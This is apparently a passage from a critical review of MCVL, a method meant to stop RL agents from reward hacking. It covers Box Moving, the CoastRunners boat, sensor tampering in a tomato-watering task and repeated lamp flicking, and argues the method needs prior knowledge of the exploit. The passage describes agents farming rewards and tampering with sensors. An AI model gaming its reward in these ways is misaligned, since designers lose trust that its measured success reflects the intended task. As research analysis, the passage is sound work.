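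Only one of the seven, Box Moving, is a clear case of farming a repeatable event. The agent is supposed to push a box upwards by stepping on arrows, and the box returns to the centre when it reaches the top. A cell at the bottom gives 5 points every time the agent presses it, but the agent has to keep pushing the box down to press it. MCVL rejected the experiences that led to this loop and learned to alternate between two upward arrows, which is the loop the designer wanted. When the researchers moved the extra reward to a place where it didn't interfere with the task, MCVL accepted it.

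The other exploits mostly involve faulty sensors or tampering, such as the bucket in the tomato-watering task. The robot arm's exploit is a hidden button that gives 50 points, but only once.

In Box Moving and four other tasks, an agent rewarded by a model that was frozen after initial training did as well as one trained on the true reward. The Box Moving result therefore doesn't show that MCVL's comparison of two copies is necessary. MCVL also gave no protection without initial training, and the data for that training came from a version of Box Moving without the 5-point cell, so someone had to know about the exploit to remove it.

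Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that their method, MCVL, wouldn't stop the boat in CoastRunners from farming if the reward model had already learned to predict reward for the items the boat collects. This is a serious limitation because the designer usually meant to reward the farmed event. In the lamp room, if the starting data came from agents that switched the lamp on once, the reward model would learn to predict 1 point for doing so. The reward for the hundredth flick would match that prediction, so MCVL would accept it without a check.
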